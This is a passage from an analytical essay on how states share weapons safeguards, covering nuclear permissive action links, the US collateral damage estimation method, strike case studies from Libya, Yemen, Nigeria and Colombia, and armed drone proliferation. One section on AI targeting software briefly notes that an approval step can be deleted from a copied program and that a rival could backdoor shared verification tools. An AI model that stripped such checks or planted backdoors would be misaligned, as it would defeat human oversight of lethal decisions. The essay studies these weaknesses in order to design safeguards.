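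In 1999, a congressional committee accused China in the Cox Report of stealing American warhead designs, and American and Chinese weapons laboratories stopped cooperating. When the two sides tried to revive the cooperation a few years later, the general who ran China's weapons research asked for a letter saying that it had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of America's nuclear weapons agency could get agreement on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Relations have since worsened. In July 2026, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, held an unofficial dialogue near Beijing because strategic competition had derailed the official one (NTI, 2026).

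Hecker's account supports Ding on one important point. Hecker believes Chinese visitors cared less about particular American secrets than about how American laboratories worked, which people learn only through long contact. But his account also poses a problem for Ding, because trust between engineers was not enough in this case. Agnew's hosts trusted him enough to let him walk through their test tunnels, and American scientists were willing to help, but the transfer failed because officials refused. Officials also controlled how much trust could develop by choosing which scientists could meet and what they could discuss. Hecker championed the programme and has reason to blame Washington for its failure, but the refusals he describes do not depend on his opinion of them.

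### What Pakistan took

The US government debated sharing the locks with Pakistan at least twice, after Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, quotes the reporters David Sanger and William Broad on the debate. Nuclear scientists favoured sharing the locks, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that a transfer would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law. Some officials also feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, a concern that had already stopped the Clinton administration from sharing them with China. The Pakistanis suspected that an American device might contain a secret "kill switch".

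Pakistan had some reason to suspect the United States. When the United States prepared to attack the Taliban in 2001, Pakistan's leaders were unsure whether it would also strike their nuclear weapons, and President Musharraf reportedly moved the arsenal to at least six new secret locations. Pakistan was therefore unlikely to let American technicians open its warheads.

The help Pakistan received did not extend to the weapons themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016) cites a Pakistani officer who in 2008 acknowledged "some rudimentary equipment and some training" but called American access to nuclear weapons facilities a red line. Another official said Pakistan would accept only "non-intrusive" security measures.

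Pakistan meanwhile built up constraints that depended mainly on its own people. Under its version of the two-person rule, at least two people, and perhaps three, must authenticate a launch code. Screening of nuclear staff became stricter after investigators learned that two retired nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in August 2001 and discussed bomb design. A 2010 law lets the authorities investigate suspicious conduct and imprison current or retired staff for up to 25 years for leaking secrets. According to a scientist who worked on the weapons, Pakistan keeps each one in three or four parts at separate sites. Former military officers say that Pakistan developed its own permissive action links without American help.

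Personnel screening is a constraint that Pakistan had to adapt. Americans could describe how they vet people with access to weapons, but they could not do Pakistan's vetting for it, because that depends on local knowledge of families, religious movements and political loyalties. In 2009 the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Pakistan's personnel system had to keep improving. Storing weapons in parts makes an accidental launch less likely, but it gives thieves more sites to attack and may make a weapon's fissile core easier to carry away.

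If the former officers are right, Pakistan's lock is evidence against the view that complexity makes foreign help essential. But Ding's argument is about locks that can resist a skilled thief for a week, and the officers did not say how good Pakistan's lock is. It could be a coded switch like the American one of 1962, which any country that can build a bomb can also build.

### Law, politics and France

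The legal objection was stronger for Pakistan than for China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire nuclear weapons, and it defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China qualifies because it tested in 1964, but Pakistan first tested in 1998, so the treaty treats it as a non-nuclear-weapon state even though it has nuclear weapons. Even so, lawyers could argue over whether a device that stops a bomb from going off helps anyone make one.

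Legal limits also failed to prevent nuclear assistance when a president wanted to provide it. Three American administrations had refused nuclear cooperation with France before Richard Nixon reversed the policy. Tertrais's *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation* identifies 1970 as the turning point. DefenceTalk reports that Nixon's government had concluded that it could not stop the French programme and should use it as leverage. American law barred direct help, so officials used "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their work and the Americans indicated whether it was on the right track.

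As early as 1971, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, listed nuclear weapons safety as one of three areas of possible aid to France, along with advanced computers and ballistic missiles, according to a memorandum in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. By June 1972 the administration was briefing a British diplomat on the plans. *Guidance on Nuclear Weapons Safety Talks with French* (Handyside, 1972), a cable from the State Department's top-secret files, set out what to tell him. *Ballistic Missile and Nuclear Safety Program* (Walsh, 1974) summarised the missile assistance and the safety talks for the secretary of defense and described ways to expand them.

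France's case suggests that legal limits make cooperation harder but don't prevent it, because a government that cares enough will find a loophole and keep quiet. The political risk was greater with China. After the Cox Report, few American politicians wanted to be seen helping Chinese weapon scientists with anything, and officials balked even at writing a letter that called past cooperation useful.

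The fear of hidden access fits better with Ding's view, because it is a form of distrust. It also applies mainly to hardware and joint engineering, because nobody can hide a kill switch in a published principle. Lewis mentions a friend who argued after Pakistan's 1999 coup that the United States should declassify basic information about the locks. Pakistan could then have built its own without letting Americans near its warheads, and the United States would have revealed little about its newer designs.

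The cases suggest that a complex transfer requires a government willing to accept the legal and political consequences and engineers who trust one another. Russia met both conditions in the 1990s. In China's case, the engineers had goodwill but the government's willingness was missing, and Pakistan met neither condition. Sharing a simple idea has such minor consequences that even bitter rivals may do it.

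### Offered and installed

The evidence that the United States offered help is much stronger than the evidence that anyone used it, because diplomats write memoranda about talks, while what is inside a warhead is among a state's best-kept secrets.

| State | What the United States shared | Evidence of locks or other safeguards in use |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | The idea of the lock, 1961–63 | Podvig: blocking devices came "much later" than the early weapons |
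| France | Safety talks in the 1970s | Declassified summaries mention talks, not fitted devices |
| China | Methods for protecting nuclear materials, but no locks | Civilian sites improved; Los Alamos scientists guessed that Russia had helped with locks |
| Pakistan | Training and basic equipment, but no locks | Former officers say that Pakistan built its own |
| Russia | Complex safety and security methods, 1994–2007 | Years of joint work, but outsiders cannot inspect the warheads |

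The Soviet case is the most important because people so often cite it as a success. Podvig (2025) explains that Soviet commanders at first relied on the ordinary chain of command. An order to use nuclear weapons contained an authorisation code, which the unit compared with a code that the General Staff had distributed in advance. The code let the crew confirm that an order was genuine, but it did not physically prevent them from firing without an order. Soviet engineers eventually added blocking devices, and may have done so because of what the Americans told them or because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to distrust officers who held nuclear weapons.

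In 1994, the Los Alamos white paper suggested that Russia might have helped China with locks. Hecker has since reported on a thorough review of Russian open sources, which shows that the two countries' weapons laboratories have worked together since the early 1990s but contains little about nuclear safety or security. The guess could still be right, since neither country would publicize such help, but it has gained no support in thirty years.

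Hecker also writes that he is unsure how far China's defence complex adopted the protections for nuclear materials, because the Americans lost contact with it after 1999. But later he says he believes cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, since the weapons complex could learn from China's civilian institute. That inference is reasonable given how the organisations are connected, but no American has inspected the results.

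China made at least one important safety improvement without American help. It says it demonstrated insensitive high explosive in a nuclear test in July 1996, its last before it signed the treaty banning such tests. A capable state can therefore develop some safety features alone, given time, but for three decades China's bombs were more likely to go off in an accident than they needed to be.

### Whether safety aid encourages risk

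Some opponents of sharing locks argue that states take more risks with weapons they consider safer. A state that fears its own officers may keep its warheads in pieces under guard. If it gets reliable locks, it may assemble the warheads, load them onto trucks and send them to the front. Sharing locks could also lead other governments to expect that the world will forgive them for building a bomb and then pay to make it safe.

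Sharing a lock backfires only if the owner responds by increasing the number of assembled weapons by a larger factor than the lock reduces the risk from each one. The expected number of incidents per year is about the number of assembled weapons multiplied by the yearly chance that somebody misuses or steals a given weapon. If a lock cuts that chance to a tenth and the owner assembles five times as many weapons, the expected number of incidents falls by half, but if the owner assembles twenty times as many, it doubles.

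Pakistan offers a partial test. It kept its nuclear weapons unassembled for years, and even during the crises with India in 2001 and 2002 there were no reports that it had joined warheads to missiles. In 2011 it first tested a nuclear-capable missile with a range of only 60 kilometres. Such missiles must be near the front to be useful, and an American under secretary of state warned in 2016 that battlefield nuclear weapons cannot be made as secure once deployed. Pakistani officials said the missile was a response to India's plans for a rapid conventional attack, and a former official said in July 2016 that Pakistan had not deployed it. There is no sign that locks led Pakistan to develop the missile, and it did so although the United States had refused to supply locks.

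The American experience also supports this. Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons already in Europe under shared arrangements, so the locks came after the dispersal. The objection is most convincing when a state holds back only because it fears losing control of its weapons. When an outside threat drives deployment, withholding locks mostly means the weapons go to the front without them.

### A lock for AI

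Several writers have proposed the permissive action link as a model for cooperation on AI safety. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may again find it in its own interest to make its competitors safer, and that contacts between experts now could make cooperation possible later. RAND considers it safer to discuss topics such as risk-management protocols and incident reporting than technical matters, which could help China build more capable systems.

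Given Ding's argument, this advice has a drawback. Protocols are the easiest thing to share because they contain the least tacit knowledge, but a country that copies a testing protocol doesn't also get the people who know how to apply it. If American experts discuss only documents with their counterparts, they may also fail to build the trust needed for later technical cooperation.

Bucknall and colleagues assess each kind of cooperation by whether it would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give someone a chance to do harm. On these grounds, they find that it would be easier to cooperate on shared protocols and research on verification (ways to check claims about an AI system) than on shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. Safety and capability are hard to separate in some methods. Training a model on human feedback, for instance,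 makes it both better behaved and more useful.

For targeting software, the equivalents of the simple switch are safeguards that can be described on a page, such as approval by two named people, timestamps on their reviews, planted errors and a new test after every update. An army could publish any of these without revealing how its algorithms work, and a foreign army could build them into its own software without giving outsiders access to it.

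Other safeguards, like the locks buried inside a warhead, are hard to share without revealing secrets. A serious test of whether software can recognise a rocket launcher needs images from real sensors, and those images reveal what the sensors can see. A table of the model's errors would show an adversary how to hide from it. Protections against theft or tampering can be shared in part. Bucknall and colleagues say that the specific measures guarding a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, must stay confidential, but that states could agree on general standards, as they have for cryptography. They also warn that a rival could plant a backdoor in jointly developed verification tools, and suggest developing these in the open with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. The problem is the same as with the kill switch, except that outsiders can read published code.

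The comparison fails in some important respects. A nuclear lock works because every detonation has to pass through a physical circuit, and because tampering can ruin the weapon. But a programmer with a full copy of a targeting program can delete the approval step and run the rest. Nuclear crews also hardly ever enter a live code, while the users of a targeting system might approve hundreds of strikes in a day. An extra step that takes a minute is trivial for a nuclear crew, but it would either seriously delay the users of a targeting system or lead them to approve strikes by reflex.

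A permissive action link checks who has authorised a weapon's use, but not whether the target is legitimate. It does not restrain a president who has the codes. Governments might want an AI version because it would likewise protect them from their own rogue officers, but it would not protect a clinic that the software had mistaken for a command post.

A supplier could impose a much stronger lock by running the software on its own servers and letting customers connect to it. It could then require approvals and tests, and cut off users who broke the rules. But it would also have the power that Pakistan feared, so a customer that expects to disagree with its supplier in wartime has good reason to want its own copy.

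## Targeting procedures supplied with precision weapons

A targeting procedure works only if people carry it out before each strike, whereas a nuclear lock works even when the crew doesn't want it. The United States has often supplied precision weapons with training or advice on how to avoid hitting civilians. Some recipients adopted most of the American procedure, and others adopted only parts of it.

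The procedure relies mainly on the no-strike list and collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) sets out both. The Pentagon has revised this instruction several times, most recently in July 2024, but analysts still learn the same five levels of estimation, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026).

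### Building a no-strike list

Staff first search a military database for places such as embassies, places of worship, hospitals, schools, refugee camps, prisons and dams. A command may add a second category, which covers homes, markets, power stations and police stations. Buildings of unknown purpose also belong to this second category, so analysts treat them as civilian until they learn otherwise.

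Next they find accurate coordinates for each site's centre and corners, because the software has to draw the building's outline on a map and a street address is of little use for that. Aid groups, allies and other government departments report further sites, sometimes by phone or fax, and the command may list an unconfirmed site immediately if it is in danger. The Defense Intelligence Agency checks that each building matches its entry. The command looks for other errors, such as duplicate names or coordinates that point to the middle of a city. Whenever the no-strike list or the target list changes, staff compare the two again, and planners check every target against the latest no-strike list before an attack.

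A site can also be removed from the list. A hospital, for example, loses its protection if fighters store weapons there and ignore a warning to stop. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative can change a site's status, but troops may attack before the status changes if they are taking fire from the site, or if intelligence confirms hostile use and the chance to strike will soon pass.

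A supplier could send a partner the whole list in an afternoon, but it would immediately start going out of date. To keep it current, the partner would need its own contacts with aid groups, people to check coordinates, and a way to get each change to aircrews.

### Estimating the harm

The estimation method can be summarized as five questions. Is the object a lawful target? Is anything protected within the weapon's reach? Would a different weapon or method of attack spare it? If not, how many civilians would the attack injure or kill? Is that harm excessive relative to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

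In the example of the rocket launcher beside the warehouse, the analyst confirms what the launcher is, then draws a circle around it wide enough to contain the effects of almost any conventional American weapon. If nothing protected is inside, the result is "low" and the force may use any of those weapons. If a clinic is inside, the result is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, which uses a smaller circle because it assumes a more accurate or less destructive attack. The analyst usually stops at the first low result, but always continues to the fifth level for chemical plants and buildings with both military and civilian uses.

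*Targeting* (Van Hoofstat, 2017), a set of lecture slides, gives sample radii for the circles, though the real ones depend on the weapon.

| Level | What the analyst assumes | Limit on the attack if the result is low | Sample radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon | None | 500 m |
| 2 | A precision-guided weapon | Precision-guided weapons only | 200 m |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuse | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius | 100 m |
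| 4 | An explosion underground or inside the target | Delayed fuse and a set direction of approach | 20 m |
| 5 | Some civilian harm looks unavoidable | The earlier limits, plus a casualty estimate below a set figure | – |

From the first level to the fourth, the radius in this example shrinks by a factor of 25 and the area by a factor of 625. Each step also makes the attack harder. A delayed fuse lets the ground absorb the fragments, but the bomb may then fail to destroy the launcher. The direction of attack matters because bombs tend to land beyond their aim point, but the set direction may take the aircraft over enemy air defences.

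At the first three levels, "low" means that a person standing in the open beyond the circle has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious or lethal injury. The fourth level instead requires less than 1 percent structural damage to nearby buildings. It assumes that civilians are indoors, so it does not account for anyone outdoors.

At the fifth level the analyst estimates casualties in each affected building:

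casualties = (A / 1,000) × p × d × f

A is the total floor area in square feet, p is the share of that area inside the danger zone, and d is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. The casualty factor f is 1 if any part of the building lies within the inner half of the zone's radius, and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half.

For example, a two-storey clinic might measure 100 by 60 feet and have half its floor area in the outer part of the zone. If it holds 10 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 1 by night, the daytime estimate is 12 × 0.5 × 10 × 0.25 = 15. The night estimate is 1.5, which the analyst rounds up to 2. If one corner of the clinic reached into the inner half, the estimates would rise to 60 and 6. In Van Hoofstat's slides, an imaginary headquarters in Tripoli has estimates of 250 by day and 12 by night, and may be attacked only at night.

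Under the 2009 instruction, the analyst compared the total with a cut-off in the rules of engagement. A strike above the cut-off needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president, unless they had delegated that power. The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reports. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former Pentagon adviser, told the publication that without such a figure, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties they would accept. An ally that still works from the 2009 text may be keeping a constraint that the United States has dropped.

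### What the method needs and what it misses

The Joint Targeting School teaches the method in five days. Students must score at least 80 percent on both a practical and a written exam, and anyone who fails either has to repeat the whole course. Students can do the calculations by hand, and the lesson on software comes after the exams.

The information the calculation needs is much harder to supply. Analysts need satellite or aerial images no more than 90 days old, or 180 if nothing suggests that the area has changed. They need country-specific tables of how many people occupy each type of building by day and night. They also work with weaponeers, specialists who match weapons to targets, and send questions about toxic clouds or polluted water to two separate agencies. The radius tables, which the Pentagon updates at least twice a year, cover only weapons in the American inventory. A state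 that also uses French or Chinese bombs would have to test those itself.

American commands are allowed to release the 2009 instruction to foreign governments for combined operations, but the recipients are not allowed to pass it on. A partner that depends on American tables and images has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. It may also lack usable estimates for a war that Washington does not want to be involved in.

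Even a perfect calculation leaves out many risks to civilians. The method assumes that weapons work as designed, ignores passing cars and pedestrians, and exempts most guns that fire directly at a target. It does not restrict self-defence, and nobody may use it as the only reason to delay an urgent strike. Most importantly, it depends on identifying the target correctly, and according to the 2009 instruction, most incidents of civilian harm come from misidentified targets. If analysts mistake a wedding for a meeting of fighters, they will count the guests as targets and report no civilian casualties.

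When a recipient of American weapons kills many civilians, it may lack the skill or the will to follow the targeting procedure. If it lacks skill, its errors should fall as its staff gain training and better intelligence, and some of those errors should hit its own side. If it lacks will, staff who pass every exercise will still skip steps in war, or commanders will overrule them and suffer no consequences. Weak supplier leverage is a separate failure that lets an unwilling recipient continue bad strikes without penalty, though it doesn't cause them. When leverage is weak, deliveries continue whatever the recipient does.

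### NATO in Libya

NATO members have adopted the American method more fully than anyone else. NATO, Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands all run schools that use the American course. These schools may rewrite the school description and the administrative rules, but in the lessons they can change only the identification codes and the welcome briefing. France also has its own doctrine, CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), which follows NATO's rules for writing such documents. These texts date from after NATO's air campaign in Libya (March to October 2011), so they are better evidence that the method lasted than of how well each ally knew it during the campaign.

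In Libya, NATO set itself a stricter standard than the law requires. According to the Atlantic Council, NATO told a UN commission that it had worked to a "zero expectation" of civilian death or injury. On the night of 24 May, its aircraft struck Muammar Gaddafi's headquarters in central Tripoli, less than 300 metres from apartment buildings, and harmed no civilians.

Dawn's *Nato air strikes in Libya killed 60 civilians* reports that the commission examined 20 strikes and found that five had killed 60 civilians and wounded 55. The commission still called the campaign "highly precise" and said NATO was clearly determined to avoid civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch (2012) counted at least 72 civilian dead, a third of them children. It agreed the toll was low for so much bombing and thought NATO's precautions had helped.

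The fatal strikes mostly exposed problems that the method cannot solve. Human Rights Watch's *Libya* (2012) found no clear military target at seven of the eight sites its researchers visited. The deadliest strikes, at Majer in August, hit two family compounds and killed 34 people. If these buildings had no military use, the mistake came at the first of the five questions, and careful work on the other four could not correct it. Dunya News' *NATO says only military sites targeted in Libya* reports that NATO insisted all its targets were legitimate, though the commission questioned four cases in which NATO said it had hit command centres or staging areas. The other gap is that the estimate assumes weapons don't go astray. One may have done so on 19 June, when five members of one family died in a house in a crowded district of Tripoli. NATO later accepted that "an errant weapon" might have caused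 those deaths, according to the ICRC's *Libya, NATO Intervention 2011*.

NATO seems to have followed its precautions before strikes, but Human Rights Watch found that it had neither acknowledged nor investigated dozens of deaths. Lack of skill does not explain this well, because NATO had its own strike records and answered the commission's questions about particular nights, and a private organisation had managed to find and visit the sites. No outside supplier was in a position to insist on acknowledgement or investigation, because the United States had itself taken part in the campaign.

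### The Saudi-led coalition in Yemen

The coalition that began bombing Yemen's Houthi movement in 2015 received American weapons, training, advice and no-strike information, but it did not belong to an alliance with a common targeting school. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates obtained at least $54.6 billion in military support through the Pentagon between fiscal years 2015 and 2021, according to *Yemen* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. The two countries bought most of this support, which included missiles, small bombs and training.

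Human Rights Watch reported in *US Government Watchdog Finds Flawed Weapons Monitoring* (2022) that successive administrations said they were helping the coalition reduce civilian harm through better targeting. Yet coalition strikes killed nearly 15,000 civilians, according to a letter from US senators published by Senator Warren's office. The senators also cite a 2018 strike on a school bus, reportedly with an American-made weapon, that killed 40 children. A no-strike list could not have protected the bus, because such lists mainly cover fixed sites, so the children's safety depended on somebody recognising it as a school bus.

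The US government knew little about the effects of its help. GAO found that, despite extensive reports of civilian harm, the Pentagon had not reported any possible unauthorised use of American equipment, and the State Department could not show that it had investigated any. Neither department had internal procedures for such investigations, according to Just Security's *Assessing Civilian Casualties Linked to U.S. Made Weapons in Yemen*, although the law requires the State Department to tell Congress promptly when it learns of misuse. Officials at US Central Command told GAO that they did not know how their colleagues in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi could obtain the necessary information, WTOP's *No sign US tracked if its aid was used in Yemen attacks* (2022) reports. The State Department disputed GAO's overall conclusion and sent documents in its defence, but GAO did not change its view.

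These findings are strong evidence that American leverage was weak. The United States could have withheld billions of dollars in sales, but that threat deters violations only in proportion to the chance of being caught, and the United States was hardly checking. The findings are much weaker evidence about the coalition's own motives. Lack of skill could explain many of the mistakes in 2015, but it less easily explains those made in later years, after so much paid training. Records from the coalition's planning rooms would help settle the question by showing whether planners never opened the no-strike list, checked an old version, or found the site on it and bombed anyway. The first two would suggest poor organisation, though a force that keeps neglecting the list after repeated warnings probably doesn't much want to use it.

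### Nigeria's aircraft and drones

Nigeria bought A-29 light attack aircraft from the United States, along with training meant to reduce civilian harm. A Lagos security firm cited in The Business Standard's *At least 85 civilians killed by a Nigerian army drone attack* counted about 400 Nigerian civilians killed by air strikes between 2017 and late 2023.

One of the deadliest of these strikes came on 3 December 2023, after the purchase. People in the village of Tudun Biri, in Kaduna state, had gathered that night to celebrate the Prophet Muhammad's birthday when a drone bombed them, killing at least 85. *Nigeria's military mistakes cost the country its civilians* (Onuoha and Ojewale, 2023) attributes the attack to the army's drone unit and cites survivors who said a second bomb followed the first.

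Tudun Biri doesn't show whether the training supplied with the A-29s worked, because those aircraft belong to the air force. It does show a limit of passing on a constraint through training tied to one aircraft. Nothing obliged the army to apply the same lessons to its drones, and states can often buy drones from other suppliers under different export rules.

The air force's record is harder to interpret. In December 2025 it received a delegation of American experts on civilian harm, and its chief described the cooperation as part of the force's "operational ethics and professional evolution". allAfrica's *Hours After Assuring Civilian Safety in Operations, NAF Airstrikes 'Kill' Scores* reported that air strikes killed scores of people in Borno state less than a day later. The timing is embarrassing but proves little, since no visit could change an air force overnight. In April 2026 a strike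 hit a weekly market at Jilli. US Africa Command told AFP that American forces had no part in planning the strike, sharing intelligence for it or carrying it out. Investigators would have to know which aircraft flew each mission and who had trained the crew before they could blame or clear the A-29 training.

There is good evidence that skill is lacking. Analysts quoted in Newsday blame poor intelligence, weak coordination between ground troops and aircraft, and shortcomings in pilot training and targeting equipment. Some errors also hit people on the government's side, which benefits no commander. In January 2025 a military aircraft killed at least 16 people in Zamfara state after its crew mistook local vigilantes for a criminal gang.

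Yet a force must learn from its mistakes to improve, and Nigeria's military rarely publishes its inquiries' findings. Tudun Biri was a partial exception. Human Rights Watch's *Nigerian Military Should Provide Details of Investigation into Deadly Airstrike* (2024) reports that the authorities announced that two officers would face a court martial. They also promised to release the investigation report but have not. If they did, outsiders could see whether the drone's operators had lacked information or ignored it. Comparing errors per mission between the A-29 squadron and other Nigerian units would be even more useful, because they all fight the same enemies under the same government.

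### Whether training changes soldiers' beliefs

American law requires every programme that builds up a foreign force to include some training on the law of armed conflict, human rights and civilian control of the military. Between 1999 and 2016, the United States spent almost $15 billion training more than 2.3 million foreign students, according to *Rethinking How the United States Trains Foreign Militaries* (Joyce, 2022). The country has no reliable measure of whether the lessons on norms work.

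Renanah Miles Joyce, a political scientist at Brandeis University, studied whether American training passed on norms to the Liberian army. The United States rebuilt that army after Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, and American trainers spent weeks teaching recruits about civics and human rights. Joyce found the walls of the army's headquarters lined with American doctrine that Liberia had adopted wholesale. If training can pass on norms at all, Liberia was one of the places where it was most likely to do so.

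*Soldiers' Dilemma* (Joyce, 2022) draws on a survey experiment with Liberian soldiers and more than 30 interviews with American officials, trainers and Liberian officers. In the experiment, some soldiers heard a scenario in which a civilian leader orders the army to put down protests by force. The soldiers had learned both to respect human rights and to obey civilian authority, and this order brought the two into conflict. Liberian soldiers had faced the same conflict in 1979, after 18 years of American training, when the president ordered them to fire on a crowd protesting the price of rice. They obeyed, and more than 40 people died.

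Among soldiers who did not hear the scenario, those with the most American training expressed the strongest support for human rights and civilian control, so they had learned what their trainers taught. This effect faded quickly among soldiers with less training. Soldiers who heard the scenario were less willing to put human rights first and cared more about cohesion, meaning loyalty to their unit and the army. This shift was largest among soldiers with the most American training.

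Joyce measured what soldiers said, which may not match what they would do when facing a crowd. The experiment also could not vary how much training each soldier had received, and the soldiers the army picked for extra courses may already have been more loyal to it. Still, the result undermines the common assumption that soldiers who commit abuses after training never absorbed what they were taught.

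A similar conflict can arise when a force chooses targets. An analyst learns to protect civilians and also to follow orders, and these norms clash when a commander wants to hit a target the analyst has rated "high". Joyce found that American trainers rarely make clear which norm should come first, perhaps because the US government does not want to encourage disobedience to friendly governments.

Governments also have their own reasons for accepting training. Records of more than 60,700 course attendances at the School of the Americas, a US training centre for Latin American soldiers, suggest that governments first sent soldiers to show diplomatic commitment, and sent more when a threat at home called for skills they could not teach themselves. A state may therefore want the combat skills and accept the human rights lessons in order to get them. Any comparison of trained armies with untrained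 ones also partly reflects which governments chose to send soldiers.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Joyce), Joyce concludes that training can pass on norms but will not hold them in place without accountable institutions.

### Colombia's lawyers

Colombia built some of those institutions during a long war with guerrillas and drug traffickers, after a scandal over soldiers who killed civilians between 2002 and 2008 and presented them as guerrillas killed in combat. The soldiers did this in part because the army rewarded units for high body counts.

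An American embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* describes the defence ministry's response. The ministry planned a new office for doctrine and legal advice to coordinate the legal advisers already serving with each brigade. Every mission would need a written plan covering its objective, its movements and the likely harm to bystanders, with rules of engagement to limit the use of force. Inspectors would check that units followed those rules. The ministry also intended to address the incentive behind the killings by revising the criteria for evaluating performance.

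Colombia's operational law is, on paper, a clear case of an adapted constraint. American military lawyers played a significant part in developing a course on the law of operations for the Colombian forces, according to The JAG Reporter's *New Operations Law Training for a New Chapter in Colombian History*. But the Colombians fitted the rules to their own war, in which a patrol might meet guerrillas and criminals in the same stretch of jungle. Soldiers carried two laminated cards with rules of engagement, according to Small Wars Journal. The blue card applied to drug traffickers, whom soldiers were to treat as criminals, using lethal force only as a last resort. In 2021 the Colombian air force issued its own manual for legal advisers, the *Manual de Asesoría Jurídica Operacional Aérea*.

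Colombian officers had a reason to follow targeting procedures regardless of American approval, because courts at home could prosecute them. *Aproximación al derecho operacional en Colombia* (Machado Rodríguez, 2022) describes operational law as a way to help judges and police understand how the laws of war apply when they investigate alleged violations. An officer with a written plan and a lawyer's advice can show both to an investigator. Some Colombian judicial officials suspect that the documents exist mainly to protect the military from blame. Even if they are right, officers must record the expected harm before an attack, and a prosecutor can later compare that record with what happened.

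Most of the evidence for Colombia concerns offices, courses and manuals, so it shows what the forces adopted better than how they fought. In May 2019, the *New York Times* reported that the head of the army had ordered troops to double the number of criminals and militants they killed, captured or forced to surrender, and possibly to accept more civilian casualties. The army then promised to reword its instructions, according to AFP's *Colombian army to reword controversial policy on kill orders* (2019). A general had still set such a goal after more than a decade of legal reform, but the army could no longer defend it in public.

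## Armed drones and competing suppliers

The United States began armed drone strikes in Afghanistan in the autumn of 2001. It rarely sold armed drones to other countries, but China and Turkey exported theirs, and more than fifty states now appear to have them. The rules that American officials wrote for their own strikes could have spread with the drones, and so could the conditions that selling governments attach to sales. Strike rules can apply to any drone, but only the user's own government can enforce them, whereas a seller can enforce its conditions from abroad as long as the buyer still needs the seller.

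### How the drones spread

Most counts cover medium-altitude, long-endurance drones. These are reusable aircraft, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, that can watch a target for hours and then bomb it. The counts leave out the cheaper drones that destroy themselves on impact.

Fortune (2016) found at least 10 states with armed drones. *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, put the number at 48. By November 2026 the group's country-by-country list, *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), had 54 entries, some of them doubtful. Jordan has reportedly withdrawn its drones, Ukraine's TB2s have rarely been seen since August 2022, and Turkey says the drones it sent to Somalia in 2021 belong to its own forces. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems* warns that outsiders can hardly keep track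 any more, though its estimate of around 40 states in the early 2020s fits the trend.

The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, is the best public record of who supplied military drones to whom. It lists 633 transfers of armed and unarmed drones between 1995 and September 2023, including leases and gifts. Transfers to Africa averaged about two a year until 2019 and nearly 13 a year after that. From 2018 on, China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey accounted for 65 percent of these sales, China for 26 percent and the United States for 8 percent.

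China was the leading supplier of armed drones at first. According to Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022), nine of the eleven countries that acquired them between 2013 and 2018 got them from China. Of the next eleven countries, up to 2021, only three got them from China, while six bought from Turkey. CNAS attributes Turkey's rise to quick delivery and to good publicity from its drones' use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

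### The "near certainty" standard

The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) governed American strikes on suspected terrorists outside "areas of active hostilities", so it applied in Yemen but not in Afghanistan. Before a lethal strike, officials needed near certainty that a lawful target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. They also had to conclude that capture was not feasible, that the local authorities could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable option remained. Lawyers reviewed each operational plan before it went to the president.

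The 2013 test is stricter than the usual reading of the law of war, which forbids only excessive civilian harm. A night attack on the rocket launcher beside the clinic that was expected to cause two civilian casualties could be lawful if the launcher mattered enough, but it would fail the test. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* argues that the difference is smaller than it looks, because the law may demand almost the same certainty away from war zones. If so, other states already have a similar duty there, whether or not they copied the American policy.

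The guidance did not define near certainty as a percentage. If it meant 95 percent, and if officials' forecasts were accurate, about five strikes in 100 would harm civilians. In July 2016 the Obama administration said that American drones had killed at most 116 civilians, while independent tallies were much higher, according to The Week's *The White House has released Obama's drone strike 'playbook'*. We can't use these counts to judge the rule, because they include strikes from before 2013.

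Later presidents rewrote the procedures but kept the phrase.

| Rules | Test for civilians | Approval | Ways around the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Near certainty of no harm | President decides on each operational plan | "Extraordinary circumstances"; areas of active hostilities |
| Trump, 2017 | Near certainty of no harm | President for newly targeted groups and some other cases; otherwise senior officials | Variations that agencies propose and justify |
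| Biden, 2022 | Near certainty of no harm | President approves named targets | Variances; areas of active hostilities |
| Trump, 2025 | The 2017 rules again | As in 2017 | As in 2017 |

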